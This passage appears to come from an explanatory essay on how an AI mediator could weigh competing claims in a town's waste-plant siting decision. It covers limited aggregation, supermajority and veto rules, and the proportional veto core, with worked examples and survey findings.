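| C: smaller plant | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| D: remote site | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| N: no change | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Under this rule, the smaller plant (C) wins. Maximin chose the remote site (D) because its result depends only on how the worst-off people would fare, whereas the result here also depends on what the far residents would give up.

The rule still ignores how many people are on each side. If one person lived far from the site and 99 lived near it, C would win even though D would give each of the 99 an extra point and take only one point from the other person. The result also depends on which options the AI considers. Suppose it adds the earlier plan to build the full plant beside the far residents. That plan would lose heavily, but it would raise the near residents' best outcome from 2 to 8. Their complaint about C would rise to 7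 and their complaint about D to 6, so D would win. Measuring complaints relative to no change would avoid this, but then nobody would have a complaint about either C or D, and the rule couldn't choose between them.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier one-by-one comparison a mistake, because a principle has to take everyone's reasons into account, not just the strongest on each side. He imagines a rescuer who can save one stranger on a rock or several on another. The lone stranger's reason for wanting to live balances the equal reason of one person in the larger group, but nothing balances the reasons of the others. The lone stranger therefore can't reasonably reject a principle of saving the larger group. A group still can't object as a group, but whether an individual's objection succeeds depends partly on other people's reasons.

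This argument works only when everyone's loss is of the same kind. For unequal losses, someone has to judge how many smaller ones balance a greater one, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of how to make that judgment. He now explains the case of Jones by saying that the viewers' enjoyment isn't relevant to deciding whether to leave a man in great pain. It would be relevant to scheduling routine maintenance, when the station should consider how many people will be watching. If Scanlon is right, an AI couldn't tell whether a gain should count from its size alone, and would need to know what sort of decision it was making.

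Scanlon also says we must compare general principles, not only the gains and losses in one case. In an example from Parfit, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If the AI compared only those two effects, it would have to require the gift. But under a general rule that people must give their organs to anyone who would benefit more, White could lose the organ again to the next person in need. Residents near the waste plant have a similar interest in knowing that their neighbours can't worsen their homes whenever the total gain is slightly larger than their loss. Residents farther away share that interest, since the next project may be on their street.

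### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation lets claims add up only if they are not trivial beside the strongest opposing claim. Frances Kamm first outlined a version of it, according to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed it to fit two common judgements. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but they would save one person from death before sparing any number of people a very minor harm. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, has five parts:

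1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if the decision-maker can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The decision-maker should satisfy the largest total of relevant claims, counting stronger claims for more.

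If everyone starts equally well off, each near resident has a claim of 5 points in favour of C over B, and each far resident has a claim of 2 points in favour of B over C. If a claim counts only when it is at least half as strong as the strongest opposing one, the far residents' claims don't count and C wins. If a third is enough, everyone's claims count and B wins by 150 points to 125. The winner also beats every other option in a head-to-head comparison under the same threshold, so the AI's recommendation depends on whether the threshold is above or below 0.4.

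Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, suggests a way to find the threshold: a weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it, caring about themselves as much as morality allows, could put it ahead of the stronger one. People may save themselves from paraplegia, but not from a headache, instead of saving a stranger's life, so paraplegia can count against death and a headache cannot.

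On this test, the far residents' claims count if one of them may keep 200 euros a year when giving it up would spare a stranger a loss of 500. That seems permissible, so B would win. But Voorhoeve confines his discussion to public action against naturally occurring harms, whereas the waste plant would cause the harm. Four of the near residents' 5 points are a loss compared with today. Making a neighbour 400 euros a year worse off to gain 200 seems much harder to justify, and if it isn't permissible, C wins. The AI would have to decide which description fits before it could apply the test.

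There is also some evidence that people don't draw the line this way. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, asked participants when someone may put themselves first and when small harms to others may count against a grave one. Answers to the two questions did not correlate significantly. Voorhoeve's test could still be right as a moral argument, but it doesn't seem to explain ordinary judgements.

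In *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, Liao and Lim (2024) call another form of limited aggregation the threshold approach. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe views of this type as setting a level of well-being below which people face serious obstacles to a good life. Any gain below that level takes priority over any gain above it, so the approach doesn't use a ratio between claims. For most near residents, losing 400 euros a year would probably not be such an obstacle, so the AI would add up everyone's points and choose B. If the plant would leave one neighbour disabled by asthma, preventing that would come first, however many other people gained.

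A threshold is easier to apply than a ratio, because the AI can ask what each plan would do to a person's health, home and income. But a tiny improvement for someone just below the threshold then outweighs an enormous one for someone just above it. A town would probably do better to treat the threshold as a warning that a loss needs separate attention than as an absolute rule.

### Whether limited aggregation gives inconsistent choices

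Critics argue that an option nobody chooses can change the result. In a case Voorhoeve discusses, a decision-maker must choose between saving one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger. Suppose the thousand paraplegias outweigh the death, the billion fingers outweigh the paraplegias, and a lost finger is too small to count against a death. If the decision-maker can only prevent the paraplegias or save the fingers, they should save the fingers. If they can also save the one life, they should prevent the paraplegias, even though the one person still dies. Comparing the options in pairs doesn't identify a best one, because each option loses to another.

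Voorhoeve replies that promises have similar effects. You may keep your spare room empty for the sake of privacy rather than lend it to an asylum seeker. If a friend to whom you promised a long stay then asks for the room, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may turn the friend down to take in the asylum seeker. The friend's request changes what you may do even though you don't grant it. Similarly, in the medical case, the claim of the person facing death rules out saving the fingers even though it isn't decisive.

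The comparison shows that such changes need not be irrational, but an AI would still have to consider who writes the list of options. Suppose it applies a single threshold to the whole list, counting only people who have at least half as much at stake as the person with the most. With A on the list, each near resident has 22 points at stake (the difference between A and D), and each far resident has 8 (the difference between A and N). The far residents' claims don't count because 8 is less than half of 22, so D wins. If the town drops A, each person on either side has 6 points at stake, everyone's claims count, and B wins. Removing the plan the near residents like least would therefore leave each of them 6 points worse off.

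A problem also arises when each side contains claims of different strengths. Kneer and Viehoff report an example by the philosopher Tomlin, in which one group has a dying person and the other has ten people facing severe impairment. Suppose the ten narrowly win. One person facing a mild impairment then joins the dying person, and a billion people facing the same impairment join the ten. The single mild claim counts because the strongest claim against it is only a severe impairment, while the billion mild claims don't count because they compete with a death. The dying person's group may now win, although the other group gained a billion times as many people.

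Victor Tadros's version of limited aggregation avoids this by letting small claims cancel one another even when they can't count against a large one. But his version conflicts with another common judgement, that a very small benefit shouldn't determine whose life is saved. In an example of Kamm's, a doctor can save either A or B, and saving B would leave enough medicine to cure C's sore throat. If A's and B's claims cancel out, the doctor should save B because of C's sore throat. Kneer and Viehoff found that people's resistance to this was as robust as the judgements that support limited aggregation.

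Joe Horton turned these difficulties into a general dilemma in 2018. As *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* explains it, either a losing group can overtake a winning one despite gaining fewer and weaker claims than the winner does, or two losing groups can beat two winning groups once each pair is combined. The paper argues that a limited view can avoid the first result, which would be devastating, and that the second is unavoidable but tolerable.

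The second result matters for an AI that advises several towns. Suppose a claim must be at least half as strong as its strongest opponent to count:

| Decision | Claims for the first plan | Claims for the second plan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 25 people × 5 = 125 | 40 people × 3 = 120 | First plan |
| Town 2 | 3 people × 6 = 18 | 1 person × 12 = 12 | First plan |
| Both towns as one package | 18, because the claims of 5 no longer count | 132 | Second plan |

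In the package, the claim of 12 from Town 2 excludes the claims of 5 from Town 1, although nobody's gains or losses have changed. This seems hard to accept if officials can choose how to group the decisions after seeing the figures, so they should at least settle the grouping beforehand.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, adds an argument from risk and concludes that no adequate form of limited aggregation exists. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without risk. Wu traces the conflict to assumptions about how choices made at different times should fit together. Wu rejects these assumptions, partly because they also conflict with the ordinary view that people may sometimes favour themselves. Wu's reply may save limited aggregation as a moral theory, but an AI that makes thousands of linked decisions would still need a policy for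 keeping them from adding up to a result it would have rejected.

### Judging the risk beforehand or the harm afterwards

Suppose the town could fit a cheaper filter that would give each of its 100 residents an extra 2 points but cause one of them to develop a lung disease and lose 100 points. Nobody can tell in advance who that will be, so each resident has a 1% chance of the disease, an expected loss of 1 point. Everyone therefore expects to come out 1 point ahead, and nobody has a complaint beforehand. Afterwards, one person is 98 points worse off and the other 99 are each 2 points better off. If the AI applies limited aggregation to that outcome, it should reject the filter, because gains of 2 points are trivial beside a loss of 98.

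Judging by the outcome would rule out much that people reasonably accept, since almost any large road or vaccination programme will seriously harm someone. Judging by the risk is also flawed, because the strength of a complaint can depend on whether anyone knows who will be harmed. If the AI read the medical records and found that the neighbour with asthma would fall ill, she would face a certain loss of 98 points and have an overwhelming complaint, so the town would have an incentive not to check the records.

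The AI should therefore rely on expected losses only after it has tried seriously to find out who is most at risk, and only when the risk is spread evenly. If the exhaust reached only the 25 residents who live nearby, each would have a 4% chance of the disease. Each would then have an expected loss of 4 points and a gain of 2, so they would have a complaint even before anyone fell ill.

### What surveys show about public attitudes

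Supporters of limited aggregation often appeal to common sense, and a few surveys have tested whether the public agrees. Voorhoeve reports an online survey in which 532 people judged whether any number of cases of paraplegia, or any number of mild headaches, could outweigh one young adult's death.

| Answer | Share of respondents | View it fits |
|---|---:|---|
| Paraplegia yes, headaches no | 63.9% | Limited aggregation |
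| Neither | 31.2% | Maximin |
| Both | 4.1% | Full aggregation |
| Paraplegia no, headaches yes | 0.8% | None of these |

Most of the respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the result is weak evidence about the public. Luptakova and Voorhoeve used a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom. When two groups were the same size, 44% of respondents did not always give priority to the group with the more serious condition, which conflicts with full aggregation, limited aggregation and maximin. Some of them may believe that everyone in need deserves equal access to treatment, and others may have refused to make a painful choice.

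Among the remaining 56%, about a fifth gave answers that fit full aggregation and more than half gave answers that fit limited aggregation. These groups were roughly 11% and at least 28% of the whole sample, so limited aggregation was much more popular than full aggregation but may not have had majority support. Kneer and Viehoff also found, in three experiments with 383 participants, that judgements favouring limits on aggregation were widespread.

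German legislators seem to share some of this concern for people facing bad outcomes. In an experiment by Ambuehl, they gave substantially more weight to people's least-favoured options than to their most-favoured ones when preferences conflicted, and the public largely did the same. *Intuitions of Compromise (2024)* also found that people strongly preferred multiplying benefits, a method associated with contractualism, to adding them. These results suggest that many people would want to spare the nearby residents the full plant. However, the health surveys concern deaths and serious illness, so they don't show how people would weigh a loss of 5 points against gains of 2.

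In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans, by cost-effectiveness. Their list put capping teeth above treating life-threatening appendicitis, which outraged the public. Voorhoeve takes this as support for limited aggregation, though people who wanted to give more weight to the worst off would have objected too.

*Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (Voorhoeve, 2018) describes a Dutch advisory council's 2006 proposal that public funds should not pay for treating ailments that impose only a small burden on people who are otherwise well. Luptakova and Voorhoeve report that the country's Institute for Healthcare now considers a treatment cost-effective at up to 20,000 euros per QALY if the illness deprives a patient of 0.1 to 0.4 QALYs a year, and at up to 80,000 euros if the loss is more than 0.7. If the loss is less than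 0.1, treating the illness has no claim on money that could pay for life-saving treatment.

These cut-offs are partly arbitrary, but they apply to every patient, and people can criticize them before anyone knows whom they will exclude. A town that wants its AI to use limited aggregation should also set the threshold before it sees the residents' figures. Otherwise, whoever sets the threshold can choose B or C by picking a number just below or just above 0.4.

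## Supermajority thresholds and veto rights

Adding up gains and losses, or deciding which claims are strong enough to count, requires figures that a town may not have or may not trust. Many constitutions try to protect minorities with rules that require only a count of votes. Under a supermajority rule, a change needs a larger share of the votes than a simple majority, such as two thirds, and otherwise things stay as they are. A veto lets one person or group rule out an option whatever the others want, and a unanimity rule gives everyone a veto.

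### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The best-known case for high thresholds comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they imagine someone choosing a voting rule for a whole class of future decisions. She considers two costs, which both depend on how many people must agree before the group can act:

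- External costs are the losses she expects from decisions that go against her. They are highest if any single person can act for the group, for instance by ordering repairs to his own street at everyone's expense. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, when she can block anything that would harm her.
- Decision costs are the time and effort she expects to spend on reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, and rise very steeply near unanimity.

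She adds the two curves together and picks the threshold at which the total is lowest.

Decision costs rise so steeply because of hold-up, which means refusing to agree in order to get better terms. If a plan needs 60 votes out of 100 and one supporter demands too much, the others can seek someone else's vote, but they can't if the plan needs all 100. The smaller plant (C) would bring the other 99 residents 321 points in total, or 32,100 euros a year, and a single far resident could refuse to vote for it unless the others handed over most of that money. If several people tried this at once, the town might build nothing, although everyone would gain from C.

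Buchanan and Tullock thought different decisions call for different thresholds. When a decision could take away someone's property or other rights, external costs stay high unless almost everyone has to agree, so people may accept long negotiations in return for protection. Their example is a zoning board that needs the consent of nearly all nearby owners before it allows a new use of land. The waste plant is a similar case.

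The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, adds that if reaching decisions took almost no time or effort, a rational person would always want unanimity. An AI mediator can save time by drafting and revising proposals in minutes, but this doesn't remove the incentive to hold out, and an AI agent negotiating for a resident might hold out longer than she would.

### How a threshold changes the result for the waste plant

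Suppose residents vote for a plan whenever it is better for them than no change.

| Votes needed | Plans that can replace no change | Most a near resident could lose |
|---|---|---:|
| 51 to 75 | A, B, C, D | 20 points |
| 76 to 100 | C, D | 0 points |

A two-thirds rule doesn't protect the near residents, because the full plant (A) still passes with 75 votes. An 80% rule protects them completely, but only because there are 25 of them. If there were 19, A would pass with 81 votes and each of the 19 would lose just as much.

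Under an 80% threshold, both C and the remote site (D) would beat no change with all 100 votes. Whichever plan came up first would then stay, because 75 residents prefer C and 25 prefer D, so neither plan could get 80 votes against the other. If the AI set the agenda, it would decide whether each far resident or each near resident got an extra point, and the unanimous vote would obscure that choice.

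The town might try to avoid this by letting a majority pick its favourite plan and then requiring 80% support for that plan. A would win the first vote and fail the second, leaving the town with no change unless enough far residents expected this and backed C. A better procedure is to drop every plan that fewer than 80 residents prefer to no change, then choose among the rest by majority. C then wins by 75 votes to 25. The AI shouldn't be free to choose between these procedures after seeing how people will vote.

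### How high a threshold must be to prevent cycles

A high enough threshold prevents the cycles that majority voting can produce. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura published a general result in 1979 that shows how high it must be. With n voters and m options, cycles are impossible if a win requires more than this many votes:

n × (m − 1) ÷ m

To see why, suppose m options form a cycle in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. No voter's ranking can be circular, so each voter agrees with at most m − 1 of the m wins. The n voters therefore supply at most n × (m − 1) votes across the m wins, so at least one win has no more than n × (m − 1) ÷ m votes.

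A threshold below (n − 1)/n of the votes would not rule out cycles among n options. MacIver (2017) points out in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* that if n equal groups hold rotated versions of the same ranking, each win in the cycle has exactly this share. So no fixed threshold short of unanimity rules out cycles for every number of options.

With five options and 100 residents, the limit is 80, so the town would need to require 81 votes. With 32 options, the number of statements the Habermas Machine might draft, the threshold would have to be 97. An AI that keeps adding options can therefore undo the protection against cycles. Preventing cycles also doesn't guarantee a single winner. With a threshold of 81 votes, nothing on the town's list can beat A, B, C or D, so any of the four would stay if it were already in place.

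A much lower threshold can work if people's views are not too divided. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no challenger can win 64% of the vote against the option preferred by the "mean voter", whose views are the average of everyone's. With two issues, each voter's views can be plotted as a point on a map. If voters are spread evenly over an area with no gaps or dents, and each prefers the closer option, a line halfway between the average position and the challenger separates the two options' supporters. The challenger's side can contain at most five ninths of the voters, or about 56%. With more issues, this limit rises towards 63.2% but never exceeds it.

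Long before anyone proved this result, Venice used a similar threshold to elect its doge, or head of state, under a procedure developed in 1268. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, find that the Venetian threshold agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula.

The waste plant case doesn't meet the conditions because the residents form two separate groups. The mean voter prefers the plant with filters (B), which has the largest total gain, but A beats B with 75% of the vote. The 64% rule is therefore least reliable when a compact group faces a loss that nobody else shares.

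### How often people lose under each rule

Majority rule is the best choice for someone who doesn't know what proposals will come up and wants to be on the losing side as rarely as possible, whether by supporting a proposal that fails or opposing one that passes. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor showed this in 1969. Under majority rule the smaller side always loses, while a higher threshold sometimes lets the smaller side block the larger.

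If five voters are each equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, a given voter loses 31% of the time under majority rule, 38% if four votes are needed, and 47% under unanimity.

The result treats all losses as equal, so it doesn't settle what to do when a harmful change would hurt some people far more than a missed improvement would hurt others. If each opponent loses L times as much as each supporter gains, total gains exceed total losses only when supporters make up more than L ÷ (L + 1) of the voters. The table applies this threshold to five possible changes to the town's plan.

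| Change | Gain for each far resident | Loss for each near resident | Support above which gains exceed losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From N to B | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| From D to C | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| From N to A | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| From C to B | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| From B to A | 2 | 16 | 89% |

All five changes have 75% support, so any fixed threshold either passes them all or blocks them all. But by the total of gains and losses, the first four should pass and the move from B to A should fail. An AI that has reasonable estimates of the gains and losses should use them, and keep a fixed threshold for cases where it knows only how people would vote.

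### Which minorities a threshold protects

A supermajority rule protects whoever prefers the status quo. If the full plant were already running, the near residents would need 80 votes to switch to the plant with filters. Even if 54 far residents joined them, they would have only 79.

A higher threshold can also make a small group irrelevant. Suppose a town has three neighbourhoods of 40, 40 and 20 people, each of which votes together. Under majority rule, any two can pass a proposal, so the smallest is as useful an ally as the others. Under a two-thirds rule, only the two large neighbourhoods can pass a proposal without the third, so the small one loses all its influence. If the threshold is above 80%, all three must agree, and the neighbourhood that most likes the existing arrangement has the strongest position.

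This supports majority rule when alliances shift from one issue to the next, because a losing group can then win over part of the winning side with a better offer. It is little help to residents near the waste plant, who face 75 people with the same interests in a decision the town will make only once.

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, argues that supermajority rules may reduce the risks of majority decisions but bring biased judgements of their own. *When Should the Majority Rule?* recounts her observation that limits on majorities often benefited powerful people. They included slaveholders in the American South and later the defenders of Jim Crow, the South's system of racial segregation. Southern senators used the filibuster, which lets a minority of the US Senate hold up a bill, against civil rights laws. The minority with a veto in these cases was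 not the one with the most to lose.

Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, objects that Schwartzberg's alternative also favours the status quo. For constitutional amendments, for example, she would require a second majority vote in the legislature after a delay, followed by ratification. Posner is right that this slows change, but a lasting majority can still get its way, whereas a minority with a veto could block it indefinitely. For the waste plant, the delay before a second vote would give the town time to investigate health risks, but nothing else about the second vote would stop the far residents from choosing A again.

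A threshold that works in a committee may also be too demanding for a town. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, argue that the US Constitution has become substantially harder to amend because the bodies that vote on amendments have grown. The share of members who vote in favor varies more by chance in a small group than in a large one. If each member independently has a 60% chance of supporting a proposal, it has about a 65% chance of winning at least two thirds of the votes in a group of three, but only about a 10% chance in a group of 99.

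### When failing to agree is the worst outcome

Options C and D create a different problem at 80%, because everyone prefers either plan to no change but the two groups disagree about which is better. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) studies a committee that keeps voting until one of two options reaches the threshold, although repeated voting is a burden. Requiring a supermajority moves power from the median voter to more extreme voters. Kwiek also finds that simple majority rule falls short of the best achievable result because it ignores how strongly people feel.

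Eliaz, Ray and Razin (2007), in *Group decision-making in the shadow of disagreement*, model a single decision of this kind, in which people can avoid deadlock by declaring themselves neutral. Applied to the town, it works as follows:

1. Each resident insists on C, insists on D or stays neutral.
2. A plan qualifies if the people who named it and the people who stayed neutral add up to at least 80. So 21 residents who insist on D can disqualify C, and the reverse.
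3. If one plan qualifies, the town adopts it. If both qualify, it tosses a coin. If neither does, it makes no change.

Whether a resident insists on her favourite plan matters only if exactly 20 others are insisting on it. If the other side has not blocked the plan, insisting makes it win instead of going to a coin toss, which gains half a point for a near or far resident. If the other side has blocked it and she insists, the result is no change rather than her second choice, which loses a near resident 1 point and a far resident 3.

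The near resident has less to lose if the talks fail, so she has more reason to insist, even though both residents see the same 1-point difference between C and D. Eliaz and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in their model depends on relative intensity, not absolute intensity, so a refusal to compromise is poor evidence of how large someone's stake is.

The model always has an equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, in which the majority insists more readily and usually wins. A large enough group, often around ten people, can also have an equilibrium in which the minority insists more readily. Eliaz and colleagues prove that the minority then wins more often than the majority. In large groups, this requires a minority bigger than the share needed to block a plan. The near residents' 25% is enough under an 80% rule but not under a two-thirds rule.

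Raising the threshold further doesn't always help the minority, because it also makes blocking easier for the other side. In one example with 1,000 people and an expected minority of 40%, the minority equilibrium exists when a plan needs 700 people but not when it needs 990.

The minority in the model wins because people expect it to hold firm and others give way. It doesn't care more as a group, since both sides' intensities come from the same distribution. An AI that published a forecast of which side would back down could make that forecast come true. The model doesn't cover A or B, because the near residents prefer no change to either and so have no reason to compromise.

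### Majority rule with a separate veto

Under unanimity, anyone with a doubt must either block the proposal or keep the doubt to herself. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) studies a rule that lets each voter choose yes, no or veto. A reform passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it.

Their model contains two kinds of voter. Some want the same result but have different evidence about whether the reform will achieve it, while others would lose from the reform whatever the evidence shows. Unanimity protects the second group but makes poor use of the first group's evidence. Under unanimity, a "no" changes the result only if everyone else votes yes. A voter may reason that so many yes votes would reflect favourable evidence, conclude that her own doubts are mistaken, and vote yes despite them. She has less reason to do this when she can vote no without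 vetoing the reform. Bouton and colleagues show that the three-answer rule protects objectors as well as unanimity does and, in its most plausible equilibrium, uses evidence at least as well as majority rule.

*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) tested the rule with groups of nine. A computer chose a red or a blue jar, each member privately saw one ball from it, and the group had to decide which jar it was. Red was the status quo, so a veto meant choosing red. In one setting, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour. In the other, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue and 30% of those in the red jar were red, so a single red ball was enough reason to choose red. The table shows how often groups chose wrongly in the second half of the experiment.

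| Setting | Majority with veto | Unanimity | Majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red and blue balls equally informative | 12.7% | 38.3% | 12.3% |
| One red ball decisive | 13.3% | 10.0% | 29.3% |

The second setting resembles a town where one resident knows that the proposed site floods. Under majority rule the other residents can outvote that person, but either kind of veto lets that person block the site.

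The participants all had the same goal, so the experiment does not show how people use vetoes when they stand to lose. In the theory, someone who would lose 1 point vetoes as readily as someone who would lose 20. For the waste plant, the rule would block A and B and let C or D through. A universal veto avoids majority rule's problem of giving grave objections too little weight, but it gives too much weight to trivial ones. If one resident would be slightly worse off under C, that person could stop it despite the other 99.

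The European Union uses something similar to the three-answer rule. Since the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, a member state can abstain from a common foreign policy decision without blocking it, unless more than a third of members abstain. An AI collecting objections could likewise let residents say either that they oppose a plan or that the town must not adopt it, and ask for evidence in the second case. That would at least show the council which objections need investigating before it votes.

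### Vetoes on any matter and vetoes tied to rights

Northern Ireland's Assembly has a veto meant to protect communities, called the "petition of concern". Under its original rules, 30 members could use it against almost any measure, which then needed support from both unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Parties used it more than 100 times in the five years to 2016.

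In November 2015 the Northern Ireland Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party, the largest unionist party, blocked it with a petition of concern. The couples who wanted to marry were also a minority, but they had no veto, and same-sex marriage became legal only after the UK Parliament intervened. Later reforms required petitions to have signatures from more than one party, but did not limit them to measures that threaten a community's rights.

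In an interview with CMC Forum, Schwartzberg recommends a more limited veto. A society that wants to protect an Indigenous group's water rights, for example, can let the group block decisions about water. She thinks this is much more helpful than a general supermajority threshold, because a vulnerable minority may be too small to block anything that way. The waste plant's neighbour with asthma is one person out of 100, so she could stop a plan alone only under a unanimity rule. A veto limited to serious harm to health would let her stop it without also letting a healthy resident who lives far away hold up C to extract money.

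The AI can gather medical evidence and pollution estimates to help decide whether a harm qualifies for a veto, but it shouldn't have the final say, particularly if it drafted the plan. The town could list the protected interests beforehand, such as health and the ability to stay in one's home, and let an independent panel rule on each claim. The veto would lapse once a revised plan removed the danger. Residents couldn't use a power to block changes against a harmful plant that was already running, so the same protection should let them demand that the town act.

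Most near residents probably couldn't use a veto this narrow against B. To stop B, they would need a wider power to block plans, perhaps one that grew with the size of their group. Or they might accept B in return for payment.

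## Vetoes in proportion to a group's size

A fixed threshold gives a minority either full power to block a plan or none, and a universal veto gives one resident as much power as fifty. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed letting each group rule out a share of the options proportional to its share of the voters. The options that no group can rule out form the proportional veto core.

Moulin extended voting by veto, a procedure the economist Dennis Mueller designed in 1978 to protect individuals from unfair treatment. Each member of a group makes one proposal, and the status quo is added to the list. The members then take turns striking off the remaining option they like least. A town of 100 residents would start with 101 options and end with one, and nobody would be left with their least favorite option. In Mueller's procedure, the order of turns can change the result and there must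 be exactly one more option than there are voters, but Moulin's version has neither problem.

Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give an example with 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank them *a*, *b*, *c* and forty rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Majority rule picks *a*, but the veto core contains only *b*. They think *a* may be the better choice if the options are candidates for president, because 60% of the public would constantly challenge *b*. If the options are meeting times, *b* is better, because *a* would leave the hall half empty. If they are settlements of an armed conflict, *a* is unlikely to stop the violence. The waste plant is more like the meeting or the settlement, because the people who lose have to live with the result every day.

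### How the veto core decides the waste plant

A group that makes up a share s of the voters blocks an option if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − s of the options to that one. The near residents are 25% of the town, so they block a plan if they all prefer more than 75% of the options to it. For the far residents, who are the other 75%, the threshold is only 25%.

| Option | Share of options that all near residents prefer | Share of options that all far residents prefer | Who blocks it |
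|---|---:|---:|---|
| A: full plant | 0.8 | 0 | Near residents |
| B: plant with filters | 0.6 | 0.2 | Nobody |
| C: smaller plant | 0.2 | 0.4 | Far residents |
| D: remote site | 0 | 0.6 | Far residents |
| N: no change | 0.4 | 0.8 | Far residents |

A group containing both near and far residents can't block B either, because there is no option they all prefer to B. So B is the only option left. Adding up the gains and losses also led to B, but the veto core can be found from each resident's ranking alone.

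The number of options a group can rule out is its share of the voters multiplied by the number of options, rounded up, minus one. The near residents' share of five options is 1.25, so they can rule out one. The far residents' share is 3.75, so they can rule out three. Moulin proved that at least one option always remains when the list is finite. He also proved that no rule of this kind that treats voters alike can rule out more options without sometimes ruling out all of them.

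The residents could form more than 10³⁰ groups, but Ianovski and Kondratev found a way for a computer to calculate the core quickly without checking them all. They also designed a procedure, veto by consumption, that picks from the core without anyone taking turns. Each option starts with 100 units, and every resident removes units at the same speed from their least favourite remaining option. Once everyone has removed four units, the far residents have used up N, D and C, the near residents have used up A, and nobody has removed any units from B.

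A resident can't gain influence by claiming a huge loss, because the ballot records only rankings. Lying about the ranking doesn't help either side here. If the near residents ranked B last to try to get C, they would use their only veto on B and end up with A. Lying can help in other cases, and Ianovski and Kondratev show that a computer can quickly find a useful lie for a voter who expects the worst option in the core to win.

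The core can also be too large to settle a decision. When preferences are random and voters greatly outnumber the options, it contains half the options on average. The town would then need another rule to choose among them.

### Small groups, decoys and the size of the loss

The near residents can block A only because there are enough of them. The table shows how the core would change if a different number of the town's 100 residents lived near the site.

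| Near residents | Options in the core |
|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | A |
| 20 | A and B |
| 21 to 39 | B |
| 40 | B and C |
| 41 to 59 | C |
| 60 to 80 | C and D |
| 81 to 99 | D |

Twenty neighbours could not block A, because they would need to prefer more than 80% of the options to it, but they prefer exactly 80%. With only 19 neighbours, the far residents could also block B, and A would win outright. One person can block her worst option only if the list has more options than the town has residents, so the neighbour with asthma would still need the separate health veto.

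A bigger weakness is that the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose the developer adds plan E, a full plant without odour controls, which would give each far resident 7 points and cost each near resident 25. Everyone prefers A to E, so nobody expects the town to build E. But the near residents can still rule out only one of the six options, and they now have to use that veto on E. They prefer only four of the six options to A, or 67%, which is less than the 75% they need to block A. The far residents now prefer two options, A and E, to B. That is 33% of the list, enough to block B. Adding E has therefore changed the result from B to A.

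The town could delete any option that is worse for everyone than some other option. This would remove E, but also N ("no change"), because everyone prefers C to it. The near residents prefer exactly 75% of the four remaining options to A, which is not quite enough to block it, so A and B both survive. They can block the full plant only if "no change" stays on the list, even though nobody wants it to win.

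In *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, Kondratev and Ianovski (2024) test whether six rules based on proportional vetoes have a related property. A rule has this property if removing an option that everyone ranks last never changes the result. This would protect against the crudest decoys, but not against E, which the far residents rank second.

The near residents could pad the list too. Suppose they added four more remote sites that they preferred to B and that the far residents liked less than C. The near residents could then block B, the far residents could no longer block C, and C would be the only option left. An AI that draws up the options could do any of this by accident. The town should settle the list before it collects rankings and treat minor variations on a plan as one option.

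The rule uses only rankings, so it also doesn't account for how much people lose. If each near resident lost 19 points under B instead of 4, they would still rank it just above A. B would still be the only option in the core, even though the town would lose 25 points overall compared with no change. If near residents lost only 5 points each under A, they would still block it, although its total of 475 would be the highest on the list.

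Rankings are more useful when scores are hard to compare. In *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, Ray Chaudhury et al. (2024) apply the core to federated learning, in which several parties train a shared AI model without pooling their data. They judge each possible model by its place in each party's ranking, and report fairer results than existing methods on several datasets.

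### Choosing among endless AI-written statements

A language model can always write another statement, so there is no complete list from which a group could claim its share. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, solve this by measuring statements by how likely the model is to write them. A group with a share s of the voters blocks a statement if all its members prefer other statements whose combined probability is more than:

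1 − s + ε

The number ε is a tolerance, and raising it makes blocking harder. Some tolerance is necessary because people might always prefer the next statement to the last, and then some group could block each one. With a tolerance of ε, the unblocked statements always have a combined probability of at least ε.

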